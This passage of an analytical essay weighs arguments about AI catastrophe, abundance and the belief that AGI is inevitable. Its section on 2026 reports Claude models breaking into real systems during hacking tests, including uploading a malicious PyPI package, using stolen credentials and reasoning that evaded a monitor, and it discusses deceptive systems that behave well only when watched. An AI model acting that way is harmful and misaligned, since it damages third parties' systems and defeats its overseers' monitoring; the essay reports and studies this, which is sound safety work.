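One failure is enough for catastrophe only if nobody can contain it. The argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 assumes nobody can, because it is about systems that would succeed if they tried. If well-behaved systems were just as capable and far more numerous, they might stop a single bad one. But developers use similar methods, so their failures may not be independent. In that case, the chance of at least one failure would be lower than the formula implies, but the systems meant to contain a failure might have the same flaw that caused it.

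Bales and colleagues argue that companies might release such a system even though a catastrophe would be bad for business. They say that well-meaning developers may not foresee the misbehaviour, and that competition leaves them less time to look for it.

### Grace's other objections

Grace thinks the argument for catastrophe relies on too strong an idea of having a goal. She imagines a robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to do so. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, so the market might favour this kind of AI.

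The reply is that systems with goals are better at long, complicated tasks, and that training might produce goals even if nobody intended it. Events since 2022 support the first claim. Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, but AI companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own. Still, an agent that finishes a program and stops is more like her rule-following employee than a machine trying to acquire every atom on Earth.

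Her objection about values is that an AI's values might not be very far from human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If someone specifying human values left out boredom, for instance, the ideal future by those values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this omission to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Programs that learn from many photographs almost never make that mistake, and a program that learned human values as well as others have learned faces might be close enough.

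But people can't check what a system would do with power it has never had, whereas they can check a face at a glance. A deceptive system might also behave well only while someone is watching, which an image generator has no reason to do. Grace makes an exception for deceptive systems, whose values could be almost anything, so her comparison is reassuring only if training does not produce them.

She also denies that human power comes from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, and adding the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. By the same reasoning, a machine somewhat smarter than a person should not be able to outdo a whole society. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so there could soon be many such machines. Grace also guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing knowledge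 and coordinating. Her argument counts against a lone genius machine seizing the world overnight, but much less against millions of copies gaining influence over years, especially if people give them control because they are useful.

Grace's last objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations. They also pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect them to exterminate us. One can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police. Grace says that this difference should then be an explicit part of the argument. Corporations would become more worrying if they replaced most of their staff with AI, because they would lose the people who now restrain them.

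She concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern but could not see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Bales and colleagues also consider the main questions unsettled.

### How models behaved in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

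The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It needed an email account, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

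The search for money is a small example of instrumental convergence, since nobody had told the model to get any. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue.

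Other findings are less alarming. The models never pursued anything beyond their assigned task, never worked with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. In a simulated version of the hacking task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack and extra safeguards are running.

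The configuration mistake doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too.

Such behaviour can also be hard to catch. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better. Careless training could make written reasoning less useful as evidence. If developers penalised a model for reporting its shortcuts, it might learn to keep taking them without reporting them.

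AI may also help solve the problem. If AI agents could do alignment research well, that work could speed up along with the rest of AI research. But they would probably make the most progress on failures that people already know how to measure, and deceptive alignment is dangerous because it is hard to measure.

### What present models can show about stronger ones

Bad behaviour in today's models shows that current training can produce it, but that behaviour won't necessarily get worse. For example, a model that misreads evidence might do so less as it becomes more capable. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a system with almost no chance of taking control has no reason to try, whatever its goals. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had a good chance of succeeding.

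Testing also has statistical limits. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, the testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about three in 10,000 similar situations. If it handled a million such situations a day, it could still misbehave about 300 times. People can usually repair the damage from such misbehavior, but not if it is a successful takeover.

The calculation also assumes that real situations resemble the tests. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal such severe misbehaviour because none included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In its later tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may not apply to the real world.

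The trend from one model to the next is more informative than any single result. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models, and that additional alignment training reduced it. If misbehaviour keeps falling as ability rises, including in tests that the models can't recognise as tests, that will be good reason to expect the next model to behave better too. Extending the trend to a system that could defeat its developers would still take some faith, because nobody can safely test that case.

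### What abundance requires

Control would prevent one kind of catastrophe, but it would not make everyone rich. The hopeful chain needs at least four more premises:

1. AI stays under human control.
2. People share its benefits widely.
3. Physical and institutional limits give way.
4. People keep political power when nobody needs their labour.

Physical limits will not disappear entirely. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects AI to make knowledge, design and analysis very cheap, while land, energy and human time remain limited. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, and that space on Earth will likely become more expensive as the economy grows. *The Mirage of Abundance*, an article in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, denies in its subtitle that AI can end scarcity.

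This is a strong objection to the claim that prices would disappear, but a weak one to the claim that poverty would, since nobody needs a house on the best beach to live well. *Why They Disagree* also records the hope that abundance would end conflicts between people with different values. The objection weakens that hope, because some of those conflicts are over land, status and power, and producing more goods would not give everyone more of these.

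Scarcity matters most to people who own nothing scarce. Suppose a household spends $70 a week on things that AI can make and $30 on rent. AI then cuts the price of those things by 90%, while rents double. The household now needs $67 a week to live as it did before, $7 for the things AI makes and $60 for rent. If it still has its $100 income, it is much better off. If it has lost its wages and receives $50 from the government, it can no longer afford its old life, even though everything except rent costs 90% less. Its landlord gains from both higher rents and lower prices.

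*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) presents a model in which rents rise only if automation still frees resources after people have bought more of the cheaper goods. People who save money on software may spend it on more software, or they may use it to outbid each other for houses. The model implies that low production costs are not enough to establish abundance, because one also has to know who receives the income and who owns the scarce assets.

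There is reason to expect some sharing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that when cooperation leads to abundance, it is more rational for rivals to cooperate than to compete. If sharing would make each side a thousand times richer, fighting to get two thousand times richer is a poor gamble. But it also notes that agreements can fail because one side can't credibly promise to keep its word, and says that radical shared abundance is possible but not guaranteed.

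### People whom the economy does not need

A government that depends on its people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AGI would remove this reason. It bases the argument on the resource curse, in which rulers who live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago compared AGI to coal and oil because only very wealthy organisations could develop it and a few would control it.

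The usual remedy is a basic income funded by taxes on the AI economy. Borretti doubts it would last. People without jobs can't go on strike, and they would find it hard to rebel if a superintelligent AI read every message they sent. The state might eventually ask why it should support them at all. He thinks laws and institutions can't solve this problem and concludes that nobody should build superintelligence.

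Borretti is right that people would lose an important source of bargaining power, but he goes too far in treating it as the only one. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies discovered its oil, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Borretti could answer that Norway's government still needs its workers, and that pensioners live among voters who expect to grow old themselves. These examples offer some hope, but they don't prove that a democracy could survive without needing anyone's labour, because no country has tried it.

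Some work may also keep its value because a person does it. *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Customers liked handwritten notes on their cups. Jobs like this could preserve some income, but baristas seem unlikely to have the leverage that miners and railway workers once had.

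People would also see much of this coming. Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual takeover include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But resistance would work best while employers and armies still needed people, so the fourth premise is much more likely to hold if people secure their rights before automation is complete.

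### Between catastrophe and utopia

The premises can fail separately, which leaves many outcomes that neither chain describes:

| Does AI stay under control? | Are the gains shared? | Do people keep political power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Abundance |
| Yes | Yes | No | Comfort that the rulers can withdraw |
| Yes | No | Yes | Great inequality, which voters could reduce |
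| Yes | No | No | A rigid society under the owners of AI |
| Mostly | Partly | Yes | Repeated accidents, which people contain |
| No | No | No | Disempowerment or extinction |

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a rigid society. It argues that AI able to replace labour would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched, and would give society less reason to care about people. Such a society might be richer than today's, but someone born without capital would have little chance of getting any by working.

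Grace sketches several milder futures. In one, AI systems try to increase Amazon's market share by broadly legal means, and people buy huge amounts of stuff and wonder whether it is too much. In another, brilliant virtual prosecutors face equally brilliant virtual defence lawyers, so the courts work much as before. Science has a brief golden age, but medicine remains slow because thinking was never its main bottleneck.

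The result could also differ from country to country. One country might share the gains while its neighbour used AI to suppress dissent.

Some of these outcomes might not last. In one of Grace's sketches, people keep AI systems in check by denying them property, votes and influence, but the systems are very persuasive and could talk people into handing over power. A society that had contained a hundred accidents could still fail to contain the next one. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people become more willing to pay for safety as they grow richer. If AI brought great wealth before it became able to cause a catastrophe, a middle outcome could make people both more able and more willing to be careful.

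## How probable is the whole chain if each step is uncertain?

Someone who finds every premise of an argument likely may still have good reason to doubt its conclusion, because the premises have to be true together. The chance that several claims are all true is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and so on for longer chains. Each factor after the first is the chance of a step in a world where all the earlier steps have already happened. For example, to estimate the chance that somebody will build AGI, one has to imagine a world where people know how to build it.

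If six steps are equally likely, the results are as follows:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

A person who is 90% sure of each of the six premises about AI should be about 53% sure of the conclusion. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, they would need to give each step about 99.1% on average. If they gave one step 95%, they would have to be certain of the other five. The inevitability claim is easier to support because it needs only the first three premises. Three steps at 90% give 73%, and 95% overall requires about 98.3% for each, which is still a lot of confidence to have in a forecast of what companies and governments will do.

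### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. The AI must also make and carry out plans, and understand what it could do with power over people. Carlsmith estimated the chance that each premise would be true by 2070, given the ones before it:

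| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Chance of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
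| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities can double their product. Raising both 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and both 40% figures to 46% gives 10.4%. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable and said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

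### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own figures. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve of the reviews. The median estimate of catastrophe is about 3%, but the estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Here are five of the reviewers beside Carlsmith, with their figures for three of the premises:

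| | Such AI is feasible | Safe AI is much harder to build | Damage grows into disempowerment | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

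Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree about whether people will be able to build such AI, yet Kokotajlo's estimate of catastrophe is more than three million times as high. They disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could contain the damage, so news of faster progress would do little to settle their argument. Such news matters more to someone like Aschenbrenner, who put the chance that such AI would be feasible by 2070 at only 25%, but by 2024 was arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027.

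In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters the same questions. They were more confident than Carlsmith that such AI would be feasible and that making it safe would be hard, with medians of 80% and 58%. But they gave only a 5% chance that trillion-dollar damage would grow into disempowerment, and their median for the whole argument was 1%. Superforecasters have since badly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to distrust their dates. But their low total came mainly from the later premises, which depend less directly on AI progress.

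### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance of winning, but Trump won. Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* when Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

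Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in arguments of this kind. People estimate the probability of a later step without fully assuming the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also avoid very high probabilities for fear of seeming overconfident, so anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into more steps.

A made-up example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance that he is weak and passes each with probability 40%. Before the contest, each stage taken by itself has a 50% chance. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, but the true chance of passing all six is

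0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%.

A candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong, so his chance of passing the last two is 72%. Yudkowsky adds that people who only imagine such a surprise find it hard to change their minds enough, even if they know they should.

Nate Soares of MIRI made the same criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. If Soares is right, this agreement is not very reassuring, because two cautious people could get similar answers simply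 by multiplying probabilities for the same number of steps.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by repeating the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But he chose those figures to be consistent with the others, so the second result isn't much of a check.

Soares's own figures are a better test. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. The extra steps did bias his estimate downward, but eight points is far too little to explain the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Most of that gap comes from their different beliefs about AI. For instance, Soares thinks AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very probably be able to kill everyone, so he expects few warnings. Carlsmith thinks a disaster that killed 50 million people might lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

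They also disagree about how closely the steps are linked. Soares expects one underlying cause, such as incompetent institutions, to make several steps go wrong together. Carlsmith accepts that this can happen, but he doubts that the technical difficulty of making AI safe has much to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He also argues that some predictions do require many separate things to happen, and that it is a mistake not to multiply the probabilities in those cases. His example is the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery.

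### Ten steps to 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a longer chain to estimate the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. This is a stricter condition than AGI alone, because the AI also has to be cheap, widely deployed and able to do physical work.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
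| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for work equal to one person's | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies build enough chips and power plants | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
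| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They acknowledge that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they made each estimate conditional on the steps before it and allowed for different technical routes.

Some of these figures now look too low, given how quickly AI has become cheaper and more capable. Setting each of the first three steps at 90% raises the product to 7.6%. The estimate for chips should then rise too, because AGI that is cheap to run probably needs fewer silicon wafers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. With that step also at 90%, the product is almost 15%, nearly 40 times the original.

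The success of earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to regulate much more once computers can do most people's jobs, and they think a country that feared losing its wealth and military power to a rival's AGI might start a war. Accounting for the links between steps therefore doesn't always raise the probability of the whole chain.

### Other routes to the same conclusion

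Even if every figure is right, the product may be too low, because the conclusion can be true when a premise is false:

P(conclusion) = P(all the premises) + P(conclusion, but some premise is false).

Leonard Dung makes this point about his argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. If a reader gives each of its four substantive premises an 80% chance, conditional on the earlier ones, they must give the conclusion at least the product of those chances, about 41%.

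Carlsmith agrees that his 5% is a lower bound. Someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release it by accident. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that obeys them. Lifland, who put Carlsmith's scenario at 30%, put all catastrophes involving AI at 35% to 40%. Kokotajlo's figures for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

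Soares goes further and argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right. For illustration, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of all three is 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three. If they had a 50% chance of surviving when any of them was missing, their overall chance of survival would be about 61%. The 22.5% is therefore a lower bound on survival, just as the 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe. The two bounds are consistent, and together they allow the chance of catastrophe to be anything from 5% to 77.5%.

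*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) gives a much longer list of what has to go right, including that researchers foresee every lethal problem in time and that the leading developers don't leak their methods. It puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Soares admits that these requirements are linked, so he doesn't simply multiply their probabilities. He says that however long the list grows, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. A commenter, titotal, objected that the list leaves out a crucial assumption, that an early AI which escaped control would defeat everyone. If people could usually stop it, many items on the list could go wrong without killing anyone.

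There are fewer ways for the inevitability claim to hold if one of its premises is false. The possibility and development premises are both necessary, because nobody can build AGI if it is impossible and nobody will have built it if everyone refrains. Only the progress premise could be false without ruling out AGI, since AGI could come from a line of research that hardly anyone is pursuing today.

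### Steps that a good story hides

Judging a prediction as a whole, without dividing it into steps, can also mislead. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion and a break can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion supplied a cause for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

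Detailed accounts of AI takeover or of a world without disease can have the same effect, because each event seems to follow naturally from the last and the reader may never ask how likely it is. Carlsmith warns that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion's probability directly, can hide how many things have to happen. He says his own argument feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discusses it with already worry about AI.

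Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends multiplying the probabilities on similar grounds. Yudkowsky had ridiculed his estimate of the chance that cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his figures had been conditional all along, but he admitted that his first version had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He still thinks that listing the steps makes people less likely to overlook obstacles, and he notes that businesses successfully use the method to predict how many potential customers will buy.

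Businesses can count how many customers drop out at each stage, but nobody has such data about superintelligence. Multiplying the premises' probabilities is therefore much more useful for finding where two people disagree about AI than for calculating the risk. Someone who is sure of catastrophe or utopia should still be able to explain why no step deserves much less than 99%, or describe other routes to the same outcome that make it more likely.

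### If "eventually" means forever

The claim that somebody will build AGI eventually needs a separate calculation, because people who want to prevent it have to succeed every year, while a builder has to succeed only once. If the chance that somebody builds it is 2% in every year, the chance that somebody has built it after t years is

1 − 0.98^t.

This comes to 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100, and it keeps rising toward certainty. The result is very different if the yearly chance starts at 2% and halves every decade. The table also includes a slower decline, in which the chance in year t is 1/(50 + t), so it starts just below 2% and falls to 1% in year 50 and 0.5% in year 150.

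| Years | Constant 2% | Slow decline | Halves every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 50% | 32% |
| 100 | 87% | 67% | 33% |
| 200 | 98% | 80% | 33% |
| Forever | 100% | 100% | 33% |

These numbers are illustrative and apply to a world that is already restraining AI development. The yearly chance today may be much higher. They are also calculated as if AGI is certainly possible. If there is a 5% chance that it isn't, the two columns that reach 100% would reach only 95%.

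Restraint can last for centuries and still fail eventually. To leave a real chance that nobody ever builds AGI, it has to strengthen fast enough that the yearly chances of someone building it add up to a finite total. If the chance halves each year, the total is 20% + 10% + 5% + … = 40%. With the slow decline, the sum grows without limit, so somebody is certain to build AGI eventually even though the chance falls every year.

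Cheaper computing and better algorithms would push the yearly chance up, so inspectors would have to keep improving just to hold it constant. To lower it, governments would need self-reinforcing safeguards, such as better detection or a taboo that strengthened with each generation. A long record of success wouldn't prove that they had such safeguards. There has been no known case of human cloning in 29 years, but even with a constant 2% chance each year, the probability of going that long without a case would be 56%.

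Delay could still be very valuable to people who need time to make AI safe. If the chance that somebody builds AGI is 20% each year, somebody will more likely than not have built it within about three years. Cutting the yearly chance to 2% extends that period to about 34 years, even though AGI would still be certain eventually.

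## Does believing AI is inevitable help to bring it about?

A forecast of AGI can make it more likely that somebody builds it, because people who believe the forecast may invest in AI, work on it or give up trying to stop it. In 1948 Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once.

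For AI, the proposed mechanism runs like this:

1. Company heads and forecasters say that AGI is coming and will be enormously valuable.
2. Investors who believe them pay for chips and data centres, and researchers move into the field.
3. Rival companies and governments fear falling behind, so they spend more too.
4. Legislators conclude that nobody can stop the technology, so they don't try.
5. Progress speeds up, which makes the original claim easier to believe.

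Fisher and Severini put most weight on the fear of falling behind. They argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They hope that a better understanding of how hard this belief is to justify would give governments and companies more room to shape AI. But doubt may not help much, because a government that sees only a 20% chance of a rival building AGI might still race if it thinks the prize is large enough.

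Believing that AGI is likely can make it more likely without being self-fulfilling. Suppose investors and governments give AGI within twenty years a probability of b, and the actual chance is 0.3 + 0.5b. The chance is then 75% if b is 90% and 35% if b is 10%, so belief makes a large difference, but the only accurate belief is 60%. Belief can be self-fulfilling only if more than one belief would be accurate. Suppose instead that investors fund the work only if they expect it to succeed, and that the chance is 80% with their money and 20% without it. A shared belief of 80% would then be accurate, and so would a shared belief of 20%.

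Belief and progress also rise together simply because progress persuades people, so it helps to look at a time when belief ran ahead of results. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recalls that in the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly from fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed to meet its own goals. Belief and rivalry had brought in the money, but nobody yet knew how to build the technology it was meant to fund.

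### Promises and Moore's law

Sociologists who study expectations ask how shared predictions about a technology influence the people who develop and fund it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies their ideas to AGI. A vague promise lasts longer than a precise one because its backers can change the details after a disappointment. The promise of AGI is vague about both what it will do and when it will arrive, so its promoters can describe it as near enough to need money now but too distant for anyone to hold them to a deadline. The paper's main example of the money is OpenAI's April 2025 funding round, which raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The paper is theoretical and does not test how much of that money depended on belief in AGI. Some investors may simply have expected OpenAI to sell more of its already popular product.

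Moore's law is the clearest case of an expectation that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted ten more years of this. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Making a new generation of chips requires machines, chemicals and design software from many companies to be ready at about the same time. In the 1990s the American chip industry began to publish roadmaps that listed what each coming generation would need, and by when. This let a company spend years on a machine that would be useless unless its suppliers and customers kept to the same schedule. Moore said that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace.

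The target helped companies coordinate, but the engineering was still hard. Intel released one generation of chips about three years late, and the last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016. The roadmaps also dealt with problems that engineers could list in advance, which nobody can do for AGI. Expectations may work more like Moore's law for the hardware behind AI, since companies have to order chips and electricity years ahead, based on what they expect to need.

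This history also weakens one argument for inevitability. Kurzweil and Altman both took Moore's law as a model for technology in general, and Fisher and Severini quote Altman's 2021 phrase "Moore's Law for everything". If the doubling lasted partly because thousands of people worked to a schedule, it is poor evidence that technology advances regardless of what people choose.

### What witnesses told the Senate

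In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for the belief in inevitability among legislators by studying six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She noted which interest each witness represented, then sorted short passages of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses kept saying that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that its development by American companies protects American values. Senators repeated all three ideas.

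William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world. Altman did not call AI inevitable, but Leach thinks he took it for granted. Altman said his company could either release its systems gradually, giving people time to adjust, or build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building it.

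Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, testified at the subcommittee's hearing. Its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, considered the experts' call for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law officers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to expect no legislation that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

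That conclusion goes further than his words do. He made a forecast about a pause, and a government can regulate AI development without pausing it. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced models. Altman had asked the subcommittee in May for a licensing agency. He and Altman both seem to have thought that AI would go ahead and that the government should regulate it, so belief in inevitability doesn't always make regulation look pointless. The belief may do more to rule out a halt than to discourage regulation.

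A thematic analysis can show which arguments people made at the hearings and who made them, but not that the witnesses changed any senator's mind, because the senators may have arrived with the same views. For example, Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally used it at the third, in September, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. The analysis also can't show how senators would have acted if they had thought AI could be stopped. To find out, researchers would have to compare the senators' positions before and after the hearings, or compare the senators with similar legislators who had heard different witnesses.

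Leach also notices that industry representatives describe AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict rules would stall it. They could reply that strict American rules would stall only American AI, while other countries carried on. That reply removes the contradiction, but it turns the claim of inevitability into a claim about competition between countries.

### Do people accept what they expect?

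Psychologists have tested whether people come to like an outcome because they think it is coming. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in the week before the US presidential election of 2000. Each survey included a prediction supposedly made by experts with an excellent record, which varied between surveys from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when they read that Gore was likely to win. Democrats showed a similar but weaker tendency towards Bush, which fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such tendency.

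In a second study, 203 students at Stanford University read that their tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of going up or down. When the change was large, students rated it more favourably the more likely it was, even if it was an increase. When the change was small, its likelihood made no difference to their ratings. People seem to adjust their wishes mainly when they have something at stake.

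These results suggest that people who hear AGI is likely could oppose it less, but later experiments found the opposite effect when a change was likely rather than certain. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Students who also read that the government would definitely lower the limits liked the idea more than those who read nothing further. Students who read that officials would probably vote for it liked it less. The differences came from students who drove often. In another experiment, with 258 Americans, people told that a ban on using phones while driving was certain cared less about being able to use them, and people told it had even a small chance of failing cared more.

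If people react to AGI in the same way, telling them that it is certain would weaken their resistance, while telling them that it is 90% likely might strengthen it. That would give speakers who want less opposition a reason to say "inevitable" rather than "very likely". But the evidence is limited. The first experiment had only about 25 people in each group, and the students in the tuition study became more favorable to an increase even when it was only 80% likely. All of these experiments measured opinions just after people had read a short text, not whether they would vote or protest differently months later.

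Expecting a change may also affect people's attitudes less than living with it. Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of people's responses to a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case, people played up the good side of the change more in the days just after it took effect than just before, although they had known it was coming. People who want to prevent AGI might therefore find more support before it exists than afterwards.

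Experiments on AI itself have tested related questions:

- Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among people who read about it as a Pandora's box. This tests whether AI sounds good or bad, and not whether it sounds certain.
- UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment that varied how soon people expected AI to take jobs. They remained cautious but did not panic, even when the date was close.
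- *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that some people gave up a guaranteed reward when they thought an AI system was predicting their choice, although they had no evidence that it could. This concerns predictions that AI makes, and not predictions about AI.

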